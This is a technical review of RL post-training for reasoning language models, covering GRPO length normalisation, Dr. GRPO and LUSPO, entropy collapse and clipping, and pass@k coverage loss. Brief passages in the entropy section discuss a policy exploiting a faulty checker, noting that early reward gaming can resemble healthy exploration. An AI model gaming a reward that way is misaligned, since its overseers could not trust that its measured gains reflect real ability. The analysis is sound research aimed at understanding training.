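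These two effects can cancel. If answers of every length are equally likely to be correct, the average advantage at each length is zero, so dividing by length changes nothing. The division matters when the text so far already makes success or failure likely. A solution that has gone wrong beyond repair will earn an advantage of −1 whether it ends after 100 tokens or 1,000. The token that ends it early gets a weight of −0.01, while the token that continues it gets −0.001, so training favours continuing. In a solution that is almost certain to succeed, training favours ending early. Wrong answers should therefore get longer and correct ones shorter.

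The growth in answer length is not a way of gaming the reward, because a long wrong answer gets no more reward than a short wrong one. It also requires at least one correct rollout in the group, since every advantage is zero if all the rollouts are wrong.

Other research groups had reproduced R1-Zero's length growth with PPO, whose published objective does not divide by length. However, Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them do, so the PPO results do not rule out the division in GRPO's loss as a cause of the growth. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence fills the same fixed length.

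### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Answers lengthened at first under both versions as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had nearly levelled off, whereas Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics, GRPO raised accuracy and length together, a pattern resembling the R1-Zero curve. Dr. GRPO reached similar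 accuracy with much less growth in length.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length term. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, which could also affect length. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, and an obvious candidate is that longer reasoning helps the model find the answer.

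Nohara and colleagues compared averaging per rollout with averaging over all the tokens in a group more cleanly. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-rollout averaging made training unstable and left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. Training was stable with either average on a model that already wrote long solutions because it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This is probably because the lengths of rollouts for the same prompt varied more for the base model, with a standard deviation of 110% of the mean, compared with 45% for the other model. When rollouts for a prompt have similar lengths, dividing by length has little effect on their relative weights.

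One of their failed experiments points to the same mechanism. Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) is meant to shorten answers. It samples 16 rollouts per prompt and, in the version they tried, trains only on the eight shortest. In both of their runs, answers ended up longer than without any length control. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the filter removes long wrong answers from training, so training doesn't discourage them.

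In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, and tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Under GRPO, correct answers grew slightly, while wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially. When they trained only on correct rollouts, the lengths of both stayed roughly constant. They conclude that DeepSeek mistook a side effect of the training setup for improved reasoning.

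The data support a large role for wrong answers in length growth, but two details weaken that conclusion. The model trained only on correct rollouts solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 71.4% under GRPO, so the run without length growth also learned less. Wrong answers also became rarer during training, and those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which tend to produce longer attempts regardless of the loss function.

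Samineni and colleagues also attribute part of the growth in length to giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Dr. GRPO does this too, without the runaway growth, so the division by length looks like the more important factor.

### The dispute over averaging

The practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends switching from averaging over all tokens to averaging per rollout if answers lengthen while accuracy stays flat. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who blame per-rollout averaging for the growth.

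The table applies both averages to a group of four rollouts. It leaves out a factor of 1/4 that appears in every entry.

| Rollout | Weight per token, per-rollout average | Weight per token, all-token average | Total weight, per-rollout average | Total weight, all-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0018 | +1 | +0.18 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0010 | +0.0018 | +1 | +1.82 |
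| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0018 | −1 | −0.18 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0018 | −1 | −1.82 |

In the table, per-rollout averaging spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over its tokens, at −0.0010 each, while all-token averaging penalises every wrong token equally. Verma wrongly attributes the thin penalty to all-token averaging. An earlier chapter of the same book correctly states that all-token averaging prevents long responses from diluting their own learning signal. The chapter that recommends per-rollout averaging describes two contrasting runs but gives no measurements from them.

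Verma is right that long rollouts dominate an all-token average. In the table, a 1,000-token rollout has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one. This extra weight encourages length if most long rollouts are correct and discourages it if most are wrong. In the mathematics runs above, the wrong answers were the ones that grew. The available runs therefore support Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, and Verma's remedy would probably make the problem worse in those runs.

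Per-rollout averaging can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find large numbers of objects in images. Early in training, short rollouts were more likely to have a positive advantage. Per-rollout averaging gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model to report fewer objects. Dividing by a constant instead of each rollout's length removed this pressure.

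*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that all-token averaging changes the balance between positive and negative updates whenever correct and wrong rollouts differ in length. If half the rollouts are correct and average 500 tokens, while the wrong ones average 1,500, the wrong rollouts have three times the total weight. The gradient of expected reward contains the same imbalance, so the imbalance alone doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction, but a few very long rollouts can dominate an update. Averaging over a group's tokens also gives each token less weight on prompts with long rollouts. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this method reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

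### Why GSPO can shorten answers

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO designed to stabilise training, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It also divides by length, but answers can get shorter during GSPO training. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute this shortening to clipping.

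After a policy has changed, training compares the new probability of each rollout with its probability when the policy sampled it. GRPO makes the comparison token by token. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole rollout,

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},$$

the geometric mean of the ratios for its tokens. If a correct rollout's ratio rises above an upper limit, or a wrong rollout's ratio falls below a lower one, the entire rollout drops out of the update. Clipping therefore removes far more tokens than it does under GRPO.

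Many recipes set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit so that unlikely but useful tokens can gain probability. Liu, Yin and colleagues used limits of 1.0025 and 0.998, so wrong rollouts reached their limit sooner and dropped out of the update more often. Correct rollouts then dominated the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model once with GRPO and once with GSPO, keeping all other settings the same. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each rollout's loss by the rollout's length, which cancels the division by length. The table compares LUSPO with GSPO on two text models.

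| Model | Objective | Mean tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the division made answers longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Both results fit the derivation, in which the direction of the effect depends on whether wrong or correct rollouts dominate the update.

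Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the longer answers, which give the model more room to explore. However, LUSPO also changes how much the model learns from each rollout, and this alone could raise accuracy. Their vision-language results are another reason for some caution about this explanation. Under GSPO, answers became shorter when the model trained on mixed visual questions, but longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 43.6% in both cases. LUSPO reached 45.6% and 45.9% with the same two training sets, so accuracy differed more between objectives than between length trends.

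Answers can also get shorter because training is going wrong. In preliminary runs, Nohara and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers shortened while its validation scores declined. With one update per batch, answers lengthened and validation scores remained stable.

### Whether longer answers are more accurate

Differences in problem difficulty can distort a comparison of long and short answers from a finished model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and was 44.4% among the longest answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% among the longest answers, a few points below its peak. A long answer is a much stronger sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 than in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, but these figures don't show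 that length caused the failures.

*Re²* (2026) found that even among 128 answers to the same problem, longer ones were less often correct. The paper suggests that a bad start causes both the length and the errors, because the model writes more while trying to recover and usually fails anyway. To test this, the researchers cut answers off partway and had the model complete them. The longer the part they kept, the more often accuracy fell well below what the model achieved from scratch.

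*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) also held the reasoning plan fixed, comparing answers that followed the same steps at different lengths. In one 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across ordinary samples, but almost none when the plan was fixed. Across reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer version was 0.5 percentage points less accurate, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 0. Extra words helped some models without reasoning training on grade-school problems, by almost 8 points in one case. When longer answers from reasoning models did better, they tended to contain more steps that checked the result. Reasoning models therefore gain almost nothing from wordier versions of the same steps, though additional steps can still be useful.

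Training experiments give more direct evidence because researchers can control answer length. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with various length penalties, producing policies with a wide range of mean answer lengths. In most cases accuracy rose with length up to an intermediate point, then levelled off or declined. For the model they tested most thoroughly, neither shorter training nor truncation explains this pattern, since it also appeared when they compared runs by computing time instead of training steps, and when they doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens.

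On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy instead rose with length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore seems to depend on difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly finds that length affects accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy on these questions is highest near the average length of the model's correct answers.

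In vision-language models, length and accuracy are easier to separate. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with GRPO. The model's accuracy rose noticeably but its answers didn't grow much longer, even though the loss for each answer was divided by its length. They then rewarded correct answers for being long in one run and for being short in another, which changed length greatly but accuracy only a little.

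Training only on hard problems made answers much longer but barely more accurate, while training only on easy ones made them shorter and more accurate. Xiao and colleagues attribute the longer answers to the larger number of wrong rollouts on hard problems, since the loss favours length among wrong answers. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO's advantages compensate for the imbalance. If one rollout in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the correct and wrong totals are equal in size. Hard problems may also need longer solutions.

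Directly rewarding length can produce padding. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to make an instruction-tuned model reason more by rewarding longer responses. Mean length grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same. *To Think or Not to Think* reports that length rewards can cause inflated answers and text that repeats in cycles.

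### Telling useful reasoning from artefact and padding

Answers can lengthen during mathematics training because of useful computation, the loss function, or padding that is rewarded or not penalised. These explanations predict different results.

| Evidence | Useful computation | Loss artefact | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where answers grow | Correct answers too, mainly on problems solved some of the time | Mostly wrong answers | Correct and wrong answers alike |
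| Added text | Checks and alternative approaches | Continuations of failed attempts | Repetition and restatement |
| New run without division by length | Growth remains | Growth shrinks or reverses | Growth remains |
| New run with length held down | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

No single row is decisive. A failed attempt can contain many genuine checks, and wrong answers may be getting longer only because they no longer include the easy problems. The new runs provide better evidence, especially in combination. If answers still lengthen after the division is removed, and holding length down then lowers accuracy, the extra text was probably helping the model solve problems.

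By these criteria, much of the late growth in answer length in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run looks like an artefact, because removing the division reduced the growth without lowering accuracy. The growth in the runs with length rewards looks like padding. Nohara and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 are consistent with the extra length being useful computation, because accuracy fell as stronger penalties shortened the answers.

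R1-Zero is harder to classify because its length curve combines correct and wrong answers, and because the comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO used models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. Its AIME accuracy rose by 55 points, so training clearly did more than lengthen wrong answers. But its researchers trained it with GRPO, which has lengthened wrong answers in several smaller models, so their claim that the growth in length came "solely" from the model's own adaptation is too strong.

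## Falling entropy when an exact checker gives the reward

Policies trained with rewards from an exact checker lose variety, and their entropy often falls close to zero. Raters' preference for typical text cannot explain this loss, because the checker's reward does not depend on wording.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the fall in entropy in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics or programming problems with GRPO and related algorithms, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The main runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy over 2,400 gradient steps came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the shares were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed little in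 the last two thirds of training.

Accuracy on the test problems rose while entropy fell, so these runs were not over-optimised. Cui and colleagues worry instead that a policy with no uncertainty left stops finding new solutions and so stops improving.

### A curve linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $H$ followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted for each model and dataset. With $a=20$ and $b=70$, for instance, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The value at zero, $b-a$, is the ceiling that the formula predicts.

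A curve with these two constants closely fit more than 200 measurements. The constants were the same for three training algorithms and changed smoothly with model size. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

The fit alone does not establish Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the policy trades entropy for performance. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, and a flexible curve can link two such quantities even if neither affects the other. Divergence from the reference model might predict accuracy just as well. The ceiling also applies only if training continues unchanged, and the researchers' own interventions later raised accuracy above the plateau of ordinary GRPO. They acknowledge that other starting models and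 training data have produced different entropy patterns, so the relation may not be universal.

### Why entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantage

For each possible next token $a$, a language model computes a number called a logit, $z_a$, and converts the logits into probabilities by $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\left[\log\pi(a)+H\right].$$

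If training changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the entropy changes by the sum of these slopes times the changes. The average of $\log\pi(a)$ is $-H$, so the sum is a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\log\pi(a)+H\right]\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\right).$$

The training algorithm determines $\Delta z_a$. With step size $\eta$ and advantage $A(a)$, an ordinary policy-gradient step changes the logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ on average. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, changes it by $\eta A(a)$, and the result is then

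$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\right).$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do.

The derivation treats every context as having its own logits, but a real network shares parameters across contexts, so an update for one context also changes the logits for others. The derivation also assumes small steps, no clipping and a fixed mix of contexts, although in practice the mix shifts as the policy changes and generates different text.

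Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. The table shows what happens when an update adds 0.5 to one token's logit. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

| Token favoured | New probabilities | New entropy (nats) | Actual change | Change predicted by the covariance |
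|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest (0.7) | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Middle (0.2) | 0.62, 0.29, 0.09 | 0.87 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Rarest (0.1) | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

A small boost to a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, here about 0.45, and raises entropy if it is below.

To test the theory, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO without clipping and calculated the covariance over whole answers. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower but still positive level. It was also higher for easy prompts than for hard ones. This would make sense if, on easy prompts, the model already gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. A sound checker would then give the highest advantage to the answers that were already most likely, which lowers entropy.

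The covariance does not depend on whether the reward is sound. If a faulty checker accepted a trick that the policy already used often, entropy would fall in the same way, but if the trick were rare, entropy would rise at first. In the example, repeatedly boosting the rarest token raises entropy to a peak of about 0.99 nats, when that token's probability reaches 37%, and entropy then falls towards zero. The early stage of gaming may therefore look like healthy exploration.

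Jin and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to rollouts with positive advantages. Likely tokens appear in most rollouts, so rewarding a rollout mostly makes already likely tokens more likely, while penalising one mostly makes them less likely. Their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started with an entropy of about 0.37 nats. Training on only the positive advantages lowered it to 0.015, and training on only the negative ones raised it to 0.88.

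*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) tracked the balance between these effects during GRPO training. Updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, and the net change approached zero as entropy levelled off.

### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token, they clip the ratio of its new probability to its old one, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%.

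The upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, identifies this asymmetry as a cause of entropy collapse. In its experiments, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and the rollouts within some groups had become nearly identical.

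The recipe's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The rare token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. If it rose by the maximum each time, it would take 22 batches to pass 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The recipe keeps the lower limit fixed because reducing it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

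In *DAPO*, Clip-Higher raised entropy and made samples more diverse. Adding it to a recipe that already excluded truncated rollouts raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. Three further changes raised it to 50%, so Clip-Higher contributed only a small part of the improvement.

Clipping speeds up the loss of entropy but is not necessary for it. If training makes only one update per batch, the policy has not yet changed when the update is computed, so every ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* points out that Clip-Higher therefore cannot help such a run. With one update per batch, the entropy of Jin and colleagues' model still fell from about 0.37 nats to 0.12. With four, it ended at 0.067 without clipping and 0.018 with it. The last figure is less than a sixth of the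 one-update result, although the reward was the same.

### Restraining a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues first tried the traditional remedies for falling entropy. An entropy bonus had little effect at small coefficients and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005 it kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other runs. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy, but lowered accuracy.

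They then looked for the tokens that mattered most. For token $y_i$ in a batch, they computed

$$c_i = \left(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\right)\left(A_i-\overline{A}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The average of $c_i$ is the covariance, and it was extremely unevenly distributed. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65.

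Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with $c_i$ between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps every token but adds a penalty on those with the highest $c_i$ for divergence from the policy that sampled the batch. It applied the penalty to 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

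| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where it plateaued under GRPO. Answers also grew steadily longer with KL-Cov, and test accuracy stayed above GRPO's. Clip-Higher raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

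*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that such methods are incomplete. It derives four factors that determine how an update changes a token's entropy, and finds that recent methods adjust only one or two of them.

### Whether low entropy lowers accuracy

The larger model's gain of over six points suggests that entropy collapse had been holding it back. But KL-Cov also changes which tokens the model learns from, so the gain may not come from the higher entropy. Jin and colleagues compared many more methods on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found little of this advantage. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and 64 attempts per problem.

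| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The last two runs differ about sixtyfold in entropy but by less than half a point in accuracy. Across all 19 trained models that Jin and colleagues tabulate, the Spearman rank correlation between final entropy and accuracy is −0.06.

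This undermines the idea that a policy must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In the run with the adaptive bonus, entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value while accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to rise. This does not contradict the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, which follows entropy and accuracy through a single run without intervention. They also saw no relation between performance and the level of entropy that their methods produced. The 32-billion-parameter results suggest that larger models benefit more from higher entropy, but Jin and colleagues' comparison does not settle this.

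Results from a smaller model were similar. In a set of Qwen2.5-3B runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was not the most accurate. The accuracy curves come from only 40 problems, so their standard error can be as large as eight percentage points, but a fuller evaluation at two model sizes led to the same conclusion.

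The source of extra entropy seems to matter more than the amount. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) changed the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts separately in two models. Adjusting the advantages of correct rollouts raised both entropy and accuracy, while adjusting those of wrong rollouts lowered entropy but still improved accuracy. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy.

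High entropy can also be a sign of trouble, which an alarm that reacted only to falling entropy would miss. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which studies training on very few examples, reports that a simple entropy bonus often led to incoherent text. *DAPO* describes an unhealthy rise in entropy and length under per-rollout averaging, with long rollouts full of gibberish and repeated words.

Low entropy did have a drawback that accuracy does not measure. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Penalising entropy made this worse, and rewarding it lessened the problem. Average accuracy on single attempts can also miss a drop in the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

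### Entropy under a random reward

A reward unrelated to the answers makes it possible to study entropy separately from learning. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each rollout of Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The advantage is then independent of the rollout's probability, so the covariance is zero on average and the formula predicts constant entropy. But entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

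The prediction fails because the formula omits clipping and the effects of larger steps. For example, a random update to a choice between two tokens might move the log-odds by one unit in either direction with equal chance. If the tokens start at 50% each, both moves lower entropy from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. If they start at 95% and 5%, one move lowers entropy from 0.20 to 0.09 nats and the other raises it to 0.38, so the average rises to 0.24. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, small random updates raise entropy on average when the more likely token has a probability above 0.824. This is consistent with the rise in entropy without clipping if the policy already gave one token a high probability at most positions.

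Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, but that was enough to reverse the trend. Cui and colleagues' methods also changed the whole entropy curve by restraining a tiny fraction of tokens.

Accuracy did not consistently follow entropy. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it often improved in the runs without clipping, where entropy rose, and sometimes declined in the runs with clipping, where entropy fell. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with clipping on harder problems from past AIME papers, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Without clipping, one distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its accuracy dropped sharply around step 150, when the gradients exploded.

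It remains unclear why accuracy improves at all under random rewards. Some researchers suspect that Qwen's mathematics models had already been trained on the MATH-500 problems. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because the distilled Llama model improved too. However, they describe that model's base and teacher as also contaminated.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, random rewards reduce the correct ones' total reward, measured from the group average, by an average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. For 12 correct rollouts out of 16, the reduction is 3. A perfect checker would have given them exactly 3, so their expected total under random rewards is zero, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why they get better.

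No behaviour could raise the expected reward in these runs, so the policy could not exploit the reward. The training algorithm alone caused the entropy collapse under clipping.

### Justified certainty and neglected routes

A fall in entropy may mean that a policy has learned to avoid mistakes, or that it has stopped considering good alternatives. These are hard to tell apart in most mathematics problems, because nobody can list all the valid next steps. In a maze, where the model moves left, right, up or down at each step, the valid steps can be listed. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, first on 30,000 solved mazes and then by reinforcement learning on 12,000 more.

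After reinforcement learning, the models visited a narrower range of squares. For the larger model, the entropy of the visits fell from 2.34 to 1.81 nats. Some of this narrowing was justified. The researchers examined 5,000 corridor squares on solution paths, where only one move leads forward, and found that reinforcement learning had made the models more certain there. Uncertainty at those squares would only have led to wasted moves or collisions with walls.

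They then changed how the larger model chose its moves in 500 mazes. One intervention blocked every move into a wall. Another steered the model away from the shortest route, so it could either take a detour of about three extra steps on average or turn back. The table gives the share of mazes solved.

| Choice of moves | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
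| Unrestricted | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Shortest route blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance when illegal moves were allowed. When they were blocked, the earlier version solved far more mazes than the trained version. The earlier version had evidently kept more probability on useful legal moves, but its collisions with walls had hidden this. The trained version had learned to avoid walls but had lost some of its ability to find a way through. Saha and colleagues interpret this as reduced exploration among valid routes, although a strong preference for a few bad legal moves would produce a similar result.

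Blocking the shortest route gives weaker evidence. It cut the success rate by 50% before reinforcement learning and by 65% after, but there were so few successes that the difference is within the margin of error.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in mathematics. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions from various advanced models. They then used a language model to merge steps with the same meaning, which gave a tree for each question with branches for the different ways to continue. In all four model families, the model trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings than the version trained only on other models' solutions. Differences in wording alone therefore do not explain the narrowing.

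Saha and colleagues confirmed this by sampling 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and grouping them by meaning. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct continuations by about two on average in one model and eight in another. The grouping did not account for correctness, so some of the lost continuations may have been mistakes.

The narrower models were nevertheless better at recovering from errors. At dead ends in the mazes, the larger model's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. When the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a partial solution to a mathematics problem, the reinforcement-trained models reached the correct answer more often, by 4 to 7 percentage points in three model families and 29 points in the fourth.

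## First-try accuracy that rises while many-try coverage falls

Training a model against an exact checker often raises the number of problems it solves on its first try but lowers the number it solves when allowed hundreds of tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k and found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

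The mathematics experiments compared Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Each model gave up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models led with one answer per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of answers. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, one trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at $k=1$ but fell behind as $k$ increased.

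To see when many-try coverage falls, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

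The first 150 steps raised held-out pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, pass@256 first rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.4%. So most of the gain in accuracy did not require the later loss of coverage.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. But a model of the same size trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$, so a model of this size can exceed its base model's coverage.

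### Objections to the comparison

A base model might gain at large $k$ through lucky guesses, especially on AIME. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing favoured the base model. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

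The trained model's token probabilities are more concentrated, which makes its samples less varied, but this explains only part of the loss in coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On one benchmark, the temperature went from 0.6 to 0.9 and entropy roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

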